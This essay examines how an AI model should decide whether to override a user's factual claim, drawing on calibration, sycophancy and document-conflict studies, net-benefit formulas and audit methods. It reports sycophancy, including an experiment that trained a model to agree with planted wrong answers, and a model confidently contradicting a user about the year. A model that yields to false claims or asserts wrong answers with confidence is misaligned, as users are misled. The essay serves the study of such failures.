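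On the conversations, the Brier score of the recalibrated token probabilities improved by 0.099 when every suggestion was wrong and by 0.134 when every suggestion was right. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions. However, suggestions that are always wrong or always right push accuracy toward 0 or 100 percent, where even a forecaster that always gives the same confidence has a low Brier score, so a comparison with that forecaster is more informative. On the questions with fixed answers, token probabilities recalibrated with ordinary Platt scaling had a Brier score only 2.0 to 6.5 percent lower than the constant forecaster's, depending on how many suggestions were right. The sorting model's score is 21 percent lower than the constant forecaster's.

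The researchers also simulated calibrated users, whose suggestions were right 20 percent of the time when they said they were 20 percent sure and 80 percent of the time when they said 80 percent. On the conversations, the Brier score of the token probabilities worsened by about 0.015 after a hesitant suggestion and improved by about 0.009 after a confident one. The model's confidence is therefore less reliable after a user honestly admits doubt.

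Their remedy is SyRoUP, a version of Platt scaling that takes the user's behavior as an additional input. It distinguishes four situations: no suggestion, a suggestion without a stated confidence, one with low confidence and one with high confidence. Where Platt scaling fits one slope a and one intercept b, SyRoUP adds an adjustment to each for the situation u:

log-odds of being right = (a + a_u) × confidence signal + (b + b_u)

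SyRoUP can therefore assign different confidence to two answers with the same token probability. For example, it would assign 0.5 when the user was hesitant and 0.8 when the user was confident, if past answers in those situations were right at those rates. It is a simple form of calibration within groups defined by what the user did.

With calibrated users, token probabilities after ordinary Platt scaling did slightly worse than a constant forecaster on the conversations, while SyRoUP made them 5.0 percent better than that forecaster. When users' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, the gain almost disappeared, and the model's own stated confidence did worse with SyRoUP than without it. SyRoUP can only use the information that users' confidence provides. Its four situations also leave out whether the model's final answer agrees with the user's suggestion, which is the main input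 an override rule needs. A developer could add it.

Users cannot easily tell when their suggestions have influenced a model's answer. Sicilia and colleagues asked people to rate how convincing Qwen2's explanations were, without telling them that half were responses to a wrong suggestion. Ratings for the two halves did not differ significantly, and only 1.5 percent of the explanations mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion.

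If training for approval makes models sycophantic, it might also damage their calibration. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to train one copy to agree with planted wrong answers. It gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and gained up to another half point for sounding certain. Sahoo trained a second copy on correct answers to trivia questions and left a third unchanged.

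On 1,000 exam questions, the ECE was 0.097 without training, 0.099 after the trivia training and 0.103 after the training to agree. The rise from 0.097 to 0.103 is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so these data don't show the "collapse" in the paper's title. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since the original model already tended to correct the planted answers. After recalibration, the ECE was 0.060 without training, 0.037 after the trivia training and 0.042 after the training to agree. The exam questions contained no user claims, so the experiment cannot show whether the training changed the model's confidence when a user pushes back, and a model that is well calibrated on these questions could still yield to every wrong objection.

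### Does less sycophancy mean better judgment?

A developer who wants an assistant to yield less can instruct it to. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts that warned models against agreeing too readily with the user but did not mention other sources. The models then adopted users' claims less often, but they also less often adopted claims from sources described to them as reliable, such as textbooks and experts. The two drops correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models and prompts, and at 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also tried altering the activations.

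They explain sycophancy as a by-product of a generally useful habit of revising answers in light of new information. Models gave more weight to claims that seemed better supported. They followed a wrong answer more often when its source was described as 90 percent accurate than when it was described as 20 percent accurate. When a user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often. The prospect of the user's approval seems to matter little, because a false claim changed the models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would.

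In signal detection terms, the prompts may have raised the model's criterion for accepting a claim without improving its sensitivity, meaning its ability to distinguish a reliable source from a user. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a model can adopt fewer claims from both while its sensitivity stays the same or improves. Suppose a model adopts 98 percent of a reliable source's claims and 78 percent of a user's, and a prompt lowers these rates to 80 and 30 percent. The distance between them on the Z scale rises slightly, from 1.28 to 1.37, so the model distinguishes the source from the user at least as well as before.

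The starting rates in this example are those of Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of users' claims and 27 percent of those from reliable sources, a distance of only about 0.2. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but on this rough measure it distinguishes less between unsupported and well-supported claims. The rates combine correct claims made after the model answered wrongly with wrong claims made after it answered correctly, so they measure how models respond to apparent support, not whether they recognize which claims are true.

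In another experiment that separates correct from wrong claims, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to zero, choosing those whose removal should most reduce sycophantic answers. The share of answers that changed under unsupported pressure from the user fell from 57 to 38 percent in Llama and from 51 to 29 percent in Qwen. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model toward the claimed answer.

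| Model | Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct, from a reliable source | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong, from the user | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct, from a reliable source | 24.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong, from the user | 16.4 | 9.4 |

After the intervention, wrong claims from users moved Llama further than correct claims from reliable sources did, so its judgment became worse. Qwen moved further in response to correct claims than wrong ones, and this gap widened slightly, from 8.5 to 9.3. The comparison is rough because the correct claims concerned questions the model had first got wrong, while the wrong claims concerned questions it had got right. Still, the same kind of intervention reduced sycophancy in both models but improved the balance between useful and harmful changes only in Qwen.

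About a third of the weights that the researchers selected using sycophancy examples were also selected using examples of reliable sources. The overlap with weights for recalling facts was about 1 percent. This is good evidence that sycophancy and trust in reliable sources partly share a mechanism in these small models, which would explain why it is hard to weaken only one of them.

A prompt can also lower a model's accuracy, in addition to shifting its criterion. Telling Llama to avoid being overly agreeable cut the share of answers it changed under user pressure from 57 to 22 percent, but its MMLU score fell from 57 to 36 percent. When users attached a reason to their claim, the same prompt lowered deference only from 90 to 79 percent. These reasons had no substance (for example, that the wording ruled out the other choices), so Llama yielded to the appearance of an argument. To find out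 whether a prompt improves an assistant's judgment, a developer has to measure hits, false alarms and ordinary accuracy separately, before and after adding it.

### Conflicts with documents

Related research tests how models respond to documents that contradict what they remember. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used questions with supporting passages and changed the answer in some of the passages. For a census that took place in 2006, an altered passage might say 1966 or even 2106. When models knew a fact well, they quickly stopped following the passage as the error grew. When they rarely or never recalled the fact without the passage, they followed the altered version more than 70 percent of the time, even if the error was blatant.

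The simplest rule for such conflicts is a fixed threshold. For example, the assistant keeps its remembered answer if its confidence is at least 0.90 and otherwise uses the document. High confidence was a good sign of knowledge in these tests. For all five models, more than 88 percent of the answers with at least 0.90 confidence were about facts that the model recalled correctly in at least 85 percent of repeated attempts.

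The threshold is the same however reliable the document is, just as a fixed threshold for overriding users is the same however often they are right. On yes/no questions with independent errors, a model with a calibrated confidence of 0.90 is right in 90 percent of its conflicts with a collection that is right half the time, but in only 8 percent of its conflicts with a reference work that is right 99 percent of the time. A threshold that is sensible for the collection would therefore be harmful for the reference work. This fits the theorem that no fixed formula for combining calibrated parties is safe.

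Zhou and colleagues weigh both sides with a procedure called SR-DCR:

1. One copy of the model reads the document and defends it. Another copy does not see the document and argues for the remembered answer.
2. A third copy follows the debate and decides whether the document is reasonable.
3. If it is, the system uses the document's answer. If it is not, the system uses the remembered answer when the confidence in that answer is at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer.

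Confidence therefore matters only after the judge has rejected the document. The table compares the accuracy of this procedure with that of a plain prompt containing four worked examples.

| Model | Method | Correct documents | Altered documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 99.3% | 42.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | SR-DCR | 94.7% | 54.5% | 74.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Plain prompt | 99.7% | 16.3% | 58.0% |
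| Claude Haiku 3.5 | SR-DCR | 95.3% | 49.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Plain prompt | 98.7% | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | SR-DCR | 91.0% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

SR-DCR made every model in the table better at resisting altered documents and worse at using correct ones. The average is calculated as if half of all documents were wrong, which is far more than a developer should expect from a good collection. With GPT-4o, SR-DCR does better than the plain prompt only if more than about 28 percent of documents are wrong, and with Claude Haiku 3.5 only above about 11 percent. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, it did worse even at 50 percent. Some of the gain therefore comes from a change of criterion that suits this test. The researchers report that SR-DCR also outperforms methods that rely on confidence alone. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may weigh documents differently.

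A longer debate can also shift the criterion, making the judge more willing to accept a document whether it is right or wrong. In a simpler version, in which a judge heard one side argue for the document and the other for the remembered answer, GPT-4o scored 70 percent with correct documents and 57 percent with altered ones after one round, and 96 and 45 percent after five rounds.

Rules for documents do not carry over directly to users. A developer can estimate how often a collection is right by checking a sample, but she knows little about most users. A document's text does not depend on the model's answer, whereas a user who pushes back has usually seen that answer and still disagrees. The user's objection is therefore more likely to have a reason behind it than a random passage that happens to conflict, and the assistant can ask for that reason. But a user can repeat an objection without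 adding any evidence, while a second independent document would add some.

The difference shrinks when users report what a document says. Shapira and colleagues found that most models followed a wrong answer nearly as often when the user said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool actually returned it. An assistant that trusts such a report as much as the document itself relies on the user's accuracy and honesty as well as the document's accuracy. If it has a search tool, it can open the document and check.

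## Which properties an override rule needs, and how to test for them

An override rule is worth having only if it does better than always deferring and always overriding, the two policies that need no rule. Suppose at first that a false override and a wrongful deference are equally bad. Compared with always deferring, a rule changes nothing in the cases where the assistant defers. In the other cases the model's answer takes the place of the user's, so

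gain over always deferring = P(override) × [P(model right | override) − P(user right | override)]

For a user who is right 80 percent of the time, this gives 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.075 for the sorting model and 1 × (0.75 − 0.80) = −0.05, a loss, for the inflated one.

An override rule must therefore avoid harm and also do some good. To avoid harm, the assistant must not override when the user is more likely to be right, so its estimates must be correct where it acts on them. An assistant that never overrides meets this requirement without any estimates. For overrides to do any good, the assistant must also find cases where the model is more likely to be right than the user, and calibration cannot create such cases.

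### The model's advantage over the user

The gain from an override rule depends on how well the rule separates cases where the model has an advantage from cases where the user does. AUROC does not measure this separation.

The flat model is right 75 percent of the time and always says so. Suppose a user is right on 95 percent of questions about her own work and 50 percent of other questions, and the two kinds are equally common. Always deferring to her gives a joint accuracy of 0.725, and always overriding her gives 0.75. If the assistant can tell the two kinds of question apart, it can defer on the first and override on the second, which gives 0.85. That is 10 points better than always overriding, even though the model's AUROC is 0.50. Conversely, the sorting model's AUROC of 0.77 doesn't help if the user is right 97 percent of the time where the model is right 95 percent of the time, and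 60 percent of the time where it is right 55 percent of the time, because the assistant should never override her.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied this idea to photographs of the eye, which doctors and an algorithm checked for damage from diabetes. They ranked the photographs by the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was largest. The error rate was about 5.5 percent for the doctors, 4 percent for the algorithm alone and 3.5 percent when they divided the photographs. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by less than ranking by both parties' predicted errors. Part of the gain came from giving the harder photographs to several doctors, which has no equivalent in a conversation with one user. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves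 more generally that, for any fixed model, the best way to divide cases is to set a threshold on the difference between the model's and the person's expected loss in each case.

That difference is hard to estimate when the person knows things the system has no access to. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that assign each case to either a person or a model. It proves that the part that makes the assignment must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when she relies on information the system lacks. An override rule has a slight advantage, because it acts after the user has spoken and can take her message into account.

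### Unequal losses and net benefit

Clinical researchers have a measure that extends the gain formula to unequal losses. A doctor who uses a risk model has to choose a probability above which she will treat a patient, and that choice implies a view of how bad needless treatment is compared with a missed illness. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this threshold, t, to score the model's decisions:

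net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / all patients

In a yes/no dispute, overriding takes the place of treating, and the threshold is K/(K + D), so t/(1 − t) is K/D:

net benefit = (justified overrides − false overrides × K/D) / all disputes

With equal losses, net benefit is the gain per dispute over always deferring. Suppose K = 3D and an assistant overrides the user in 200 of 1,000 disputes, correctly in 170 of them. Its net benefit is (170 − 30 × 3)/1,000 = 0.08, the same as if it had made 80 justified overrides and no false ones.

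Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rearranges the score as s/(1 − t) × (r − t), where s is the share of cases in which the doctor acts, r is the share of those in which acting was right, and t is the threshold. Here it gives 0.2/0.25 × (0.85 − 0.75), again 0.08. This form gives two checks. A rule beats always deferring exactly when the model's win rate among overrides is above t, and it beats always overriding exactly when the model's win rate in the disputes where the assistant deferred is below t.

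It is easy to forget the second check, which compares the rule with always overriding. If the model was right in 640 of the 800 disputes where the assistant deferred, its win rate there was 80 percent, above the 75 percent threshold. The rule did better than always deferring, but always overriding would have had a net benefit of (810 − 190 × 3)/1,000 = 0.24, three times the rule's. Even a rule that passes both checks may be far from the best available. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, cites a miscalibrated risk model that beat both fixed policies but could have done substantially better after correction.

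### Four candidate properties

The table lists a verdict for each property a developer might demand of a model's confidence. "Harm" means doing worse than always deferring to the user.

| Property | Necessary for a useful rule? | Enough to prevent harm? | Enough for a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calibration | No | Only if the user's accuracy is known and the same at every level of confidence | No |
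| High AUROC | No | No | No |
| Multicalibration | No | In yes/no disputes, if the groups include the user's disagreement | No |
| Correct p and q in disagreement cases | No, but p/q must fall on the right side of K/D | Yes | No, some cases must also clear the bar |

The case for average calibration is that it gives guarantees to someone who has to act on a prediction. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines decision calibration for a given set of possible losses. If predictions are decision calibrated, a decision maker whose losses are in the set can use the predictions alone to compute the loss she will incur on average. She also cannot do better by using a decision rule meant for other losses in the set. The paper proves that ordinary calibration of a model's confidence in its top answer gives these guarantees for one kind of decision, the choice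 between giving the answer and saying "I don't know" at a fixed loss.

Deferring to a user who is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the model's confidence, is a decision of this kind. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, deferring has an average loss of 0.2, so with equal losses average calibration is enough to keep the assistant from doing harm. The guarantee fails when the user's accuracy varies with the case, because the expected loss from deferring is then no longer fixed. This is how a calibrated confidence of 0.90 could occur with a win rate of 22 percent. The guarantee also covers only rules that use confidence alone, so a rule that also uses the topic can still do better, as with the capitals and citations.

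Average calibration isn't necessary either. If the sorting model reported 0.99 for the answers that are right 95 percent of the time and 0.30 for those that are right 55 percent of the time, its ECE would be 0.145, but the assistant would make the same decisions as before with the 80 percent user. The inflated model has a similar ECE, 0.17, and loses 12.5 points of joint accuracy with the same user. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure of the payoff a decision maker loses by taking the confidence figures at face value instead of using the best mapping from figures to actions. This loss is 0 for the sorting model and 0.125 for the inflated model. A developer who doesn't know how accurate her users are can use a stricter version, which takes the largest loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

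High AUROC is neither sufficient, as the weak model showed, nor necessary, as the flat model showed with the expert user. A higher AUROC is also not enough to decide which of two models to use. A later paper with the same main title as Vickers and Elkin's, *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models that predict prostate cancer before a biopsy. One had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit is a way to weigh the two differences together.

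Decisions based on a score can also improve while its AUROC stays the same. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested software that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation and decided which cases it could settle without a lawyer. AUROC was about 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a simple program that counted words, and elaborate ways of combining the evidence did not raise it. But recalibrating the score, removing one harmful step and controlling the error separately for "violation" and "no violation" raised the accuracy of the automatically settled cases from 85.9 to 96.8 percent. Wrong decisions that no lawyer would have reviewed fell from 3.8 to 0.5 percent of all cases. Some of that reduction came from settling fewer cases, since the percentages imply a drop from about 27 to 16 percent of the total. The rise in accuracy is still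 evidence of a better rule, particularly because always predicting a violation would have been right 89.8 percent of the time.

Multicalibration is enough to prevent harm in yes/no disputes if the developer includes "the user disagrees" among the groups. Confidence in a dispute then equals the win rate at that confidence, so comparing it with K/(K + D) gives the right decision on average. If the groups cover only topics and languages, confidence can be accurate within each group but wrong in disputes. Questions with many possible answers also require an estimate of q. Multicalibration is stricter than an override rule needs, because every level of confidence must be accurate in every group. If the user were right 60 percent of the time on both capitals and citations, the assistant should override on both, and its errors of 15 points in each direction would do no harm.

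The last candidate nearly restates the rule. Suppose that among all disputes with the same two estimates, the model is right in a share p of cases and the user in a share q. Comparing p/q with K/D then picks the better reply for each such set of disputes, so on average the rule does no worse than either fixed policy. The estimates can be wrong as long as their ratio stays on the correct side of K/D. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes the related point that miscalibration reduces net benefit most when the risk is close to the treatment threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

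Large errors matter wherever they occur. In a yes/no dispute with equal losses, the wrong choice adds |2p − 1| × D to the average loss. If p is 0.48 and the assistant estimates 0.52, it wrongly overrides the user and adds 0.04D. If p is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.95, as Gemini 3's might have been about the year, overriding adds 0.98D. A developer should therefore look for small errors near the threshold and for kinds of question on which the model is confidently wrong.

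### An audit of disagreement cases

Since none of the usual scores can certify a rule, a developer has to test the rule on actual disputes. She could do so in five steps:

1. She samples conversations in which a user makes a factual claim, and asks the model the same question in a fresh conversation without the claim. If the two answers differ, she has a disagreement case. This step is needed because an assistant that went along with a user from the start leaves no visible dispute in the transcript.
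2. She records the model's confidence, what the assistant replied, and anything the rule could use, such as the topic, the language, the date and whether the user gave a reason.
3. Graders establish the correct answer from sources independent of both parties, without knowing which answer came from the model. The answer has to be correct as of the date of the conversation. The graders set aside disputes that no source can settle and report how many there were.
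4. She computes the model's win rate among overrides, and its win rate among the disputes where the assistant deferred. Each of the model's wins in the second set is a missed correction.
5. She repeats the calculation for every group that matters, and for the disputes with large losses.

Independent graders matter because the cases are disputed by definition. If another language model grades them, it may share the first model's errors and count false overrides as justified. An automatic grader can also fail in simpler ways, as Cacioli's program did when it rejected correct names inside longer sentences.

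The correct answer does not depend on what the assistant replied, so the developer can replay the same sample with any threshold. She can plot net benefit for each ratio of losses instead of fixing one in advance. She cannot learn from a replay how users would have responded to a different reply.

The number of cases follows from a standard formula. To estimate a win rate w to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, she needs

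n = 1.96² × w(1 − w) / e²

For a win rate of 90 percent and a margin of 3 points, she needs 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384 overrides. If one conversation in 500 contains an override, she would have to read about 192,000 randomly chosen conversations. To get the same precision in each of ten equally common languages, she would need 1.92 million. She therefore has to sample disagreements directly, for instance with a classifier that flags conversations in which a user corrects the assistant or states a doubtful fact. If half of the flagged conversations contain an override, she needs to read only 768 of them to find 384 overrides. The classifier will miss some kinds of dispute, so she should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If she samples rare groups more heavily, she has to weight them down when she computes overall figures.

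An experimenter could invent disputes instead of searching for real ones, but the overall win rate would then depend on how often she made the simulated users right. Invented disputes can still measure whether the model distinguishes good objections from bad ones, but she would need real disputes to learn how often its users object with good reason.

The overall result can hide harm to a group. Suppose that 150 of the 200 overrides in the earlier example were in English, with 135 right, and 50 were in other languages, with 35 right. The overall win rate is 85 percent, above the threshold of 75 percent. Outside English it is 70 percent, and the net result there is 35 − 15 × 3 = −10. Hoessly notes that this can happen even when calibration over all cases is perfect. But with only 50 overrides, the margin of error on the 70 percent is about 13 points, so the developer needs more disputes from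 users of other languages to tell whether the rule harms them.

### Choosing a threshold from the audit

The developer may also use the audit to set the threshold, for example by choosing the lowest confidence level at which the model won 90 percent of the sampled disputes. That is risky, because a threshold can reach 90 percent in the sample partly by luck. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested the practice on models that return a probability for each option a program gives them. The threshold was meant to keep accuracy above a promised level among the answers that the program accepted without human review. When the threshold was chosen from the observed accuracy, it failed to do this in 147 of 190 evaluations.

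Learn then Test met the guarantee in all 190 cases. The procedure starts at the highest threshold and moves down. At each threshold, it tests whether results this good would have a probability of 5 percent or less if the true accuracy were below the target, and it stops at the first threshold that fails. This comparison was exploratory, and in a separate test on new questions, Learn then Test and a similar method met the guarantee in only four of six cases. The guarantee applies only to data that resemble the calibration sample.

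Using a cautious lower bound on the model's win rate, instead of the observed rate, can change the decision. If the model won 346 of 384 disputes, or 90 percent, the lower bound on its true win rate is about 87 percent at the usual 5 percent level. The observed rate would justify overriding as long as a false override was no more than nine times as bad as a wrongful deference, but the lower bound justifies it only up to a little less than seven times. When the stakes are high, even a perfect record has to be long. By Brom's formula, a target of 90 percent requires at least 28 overrides without an error, and 99 percent requires 298.

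Brom also tested how well thresholds work under other conditions. A threshold for Jev 1.13 set to give 95 percent accuracy in English reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region. Ordinary typing errors also caused thresholds calibrated on clean text to miss their accuracy targets. When the data changed over time in a way that made the models worse, choosing a new threshold in every period met the target most often. A developer should therefore repeat the audit regularly, since new events and new users change which disputes arise.

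If the win rate among overrides in the audit is too low, the assistant's confidence is probably too high in those cases, and the developer can recalibrate on the disputes or raise the threshold. If the overrides are sound but rare, the problem is discrimination, which Hoessly points out is usually much harder to fix because it takes better information or a new model.

### Checking and asking

An assistant can look a matter up before choosing between its own answer and the user's. Suppose that K = 3D and that a search settles any yes/no dispute at a loss of 0.3D in time and expense. Overriding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 3D, and deferring has one of p × D. Searching therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.3 and 0.9, so the assistant contradicts the user outright only above 0.9, instead of above 0.75. Brom derives the same upper limit, 1 − (loss from the review ÷ loss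 from a wrong action), for programs that can pass a case to a person.

Brom proves that the available information limits how accurate accepted answers can be, however a developer chooses which answers to accept. Checking adds information, which can raise that limit but never lower it, whereas no threshold can raise it. For example, a search ended Karpathy's dispute with Gemini 3.

An assistant that asks the user "Where did you see that?" or "Are you looking at it now?" may learn something it didn't know. Nalisnick and colleagues give a reason why a bare objection is less informative. They prove that even the best rule for combining a model's probabilities with a person's answer generally loses some of the person's knowledge, because the rule uses only the answer and not how likely the person thought the alternatives were.

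Asking takes the user's time, and a user who is right may be unable to say how she knows. The answer can also mislead an assistant, since Llama yielded to reasons without substance in tests by Shapira and colleagues. Questions are therefore most useful when the assistant can check the reply, such as a document or a date, or when they ask about something the user is well placed to observe.

### Faithful uncertainty

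An assistant can also state its disagreement and how sure it is. Yona and colleagues propose that the confidence a reply expresses in words should match the model's intrinsic uncertainty, which is its tendency to give conflicting answers when asked again. They call this standard faithful uncertainty. Under it, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably repeat its answer, and "I am not sure" that it might well give a different one.

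Faithfulness is easier to achieve than accuracy because a model only needs to report its own uncertainty, which a developer can measure by sampling. To avoid all errors, it would have to know which of its answers are true. Hedging also lets the assistant offer doubtful answers as guesses instead of withholding them all, including the correct ones. Yona and colleagues report that current models are far from faithful and warn that models might learn to imitate hedging, for example by expressing doubt whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of their actual uncertainty.

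Faithful uncertainty cannot replace an override rule. If Gemini 3 would have answered "2024" on every run, its claim to Karpathy that it was certain of the year was perfectly faithful but still a false override. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

Some tests also score hedged disagreement as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote human replies to people who had behaved badly in a personal conflict. The new versions acknowledged the person's view and hedged more, but kept the original verdict in 97.9 percent of cases. They still scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. In a preregistered experiment, 200 participants preferred the rewritten replies and thought the person would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was 1.5 points on a seven-point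 scale for replies by humans, but only 0.13 for replies by models. The experiment concerned moral advice and did not observe whether anyone listened, so it is only indirect evidence about factual disputes. The study does show that an auditor should score which answer a reply supports and ignore its tone. Isley and colleagues also found that telling a model to be more receptive could make it more deferential, but not when the model first committed to its own judgment.

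The main objection to hedging is that it passes the decision to the user. An assistant that says "I think it was 1848, but I'm only about 60 percent sure" leaves her to choose between two dates, the choice the rule was supposed to make. The result then depends on how well she uses the hedge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment (2026) in which people who followed an AI's advice without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with its reasoning, and a study in which users in India often took an AI's judgments to be correct whatever the stakes. Such users may disregard a hedge. In the dot experiment, participants made fairly good use of an assistant's confidence, but they saw the correct answer after every trial.

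The objection is weaker when the user has information that the assistant lacks, because she should then decide. It is also partly a matter of degree, since hedging changes the losses on both sides. Suppose that a hedge halves the harm of a false override, because the user is more likely to check, but that she accepts only 80 percent of correct corrections when they are hedged. In a yes/no dispute with K = 3D, a firm correction is worth (4p − 3) × D relative to deferring, and a hedged one is worth (2.3p − 1.5) × D. The assistant should defer when p is below 0.65, hedge between 0.65 and 0.88, and correct the user firmly above that. These figures are invented, and a developer would have to measure how her own users respond. The example shows that the assistant still needs an estimate of p before it hedges, because even a gentle correction can do more harm than good when p is low.

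Hedging is least useful when the assistant has to act. An assistant booking a train has to enter one date, even if it only thinks the date is probably the 14th. If the user says the 15th, the assistant can check the invitation or ask her to confirm before it pays. If it can do neither, it has to override her or defer to her.
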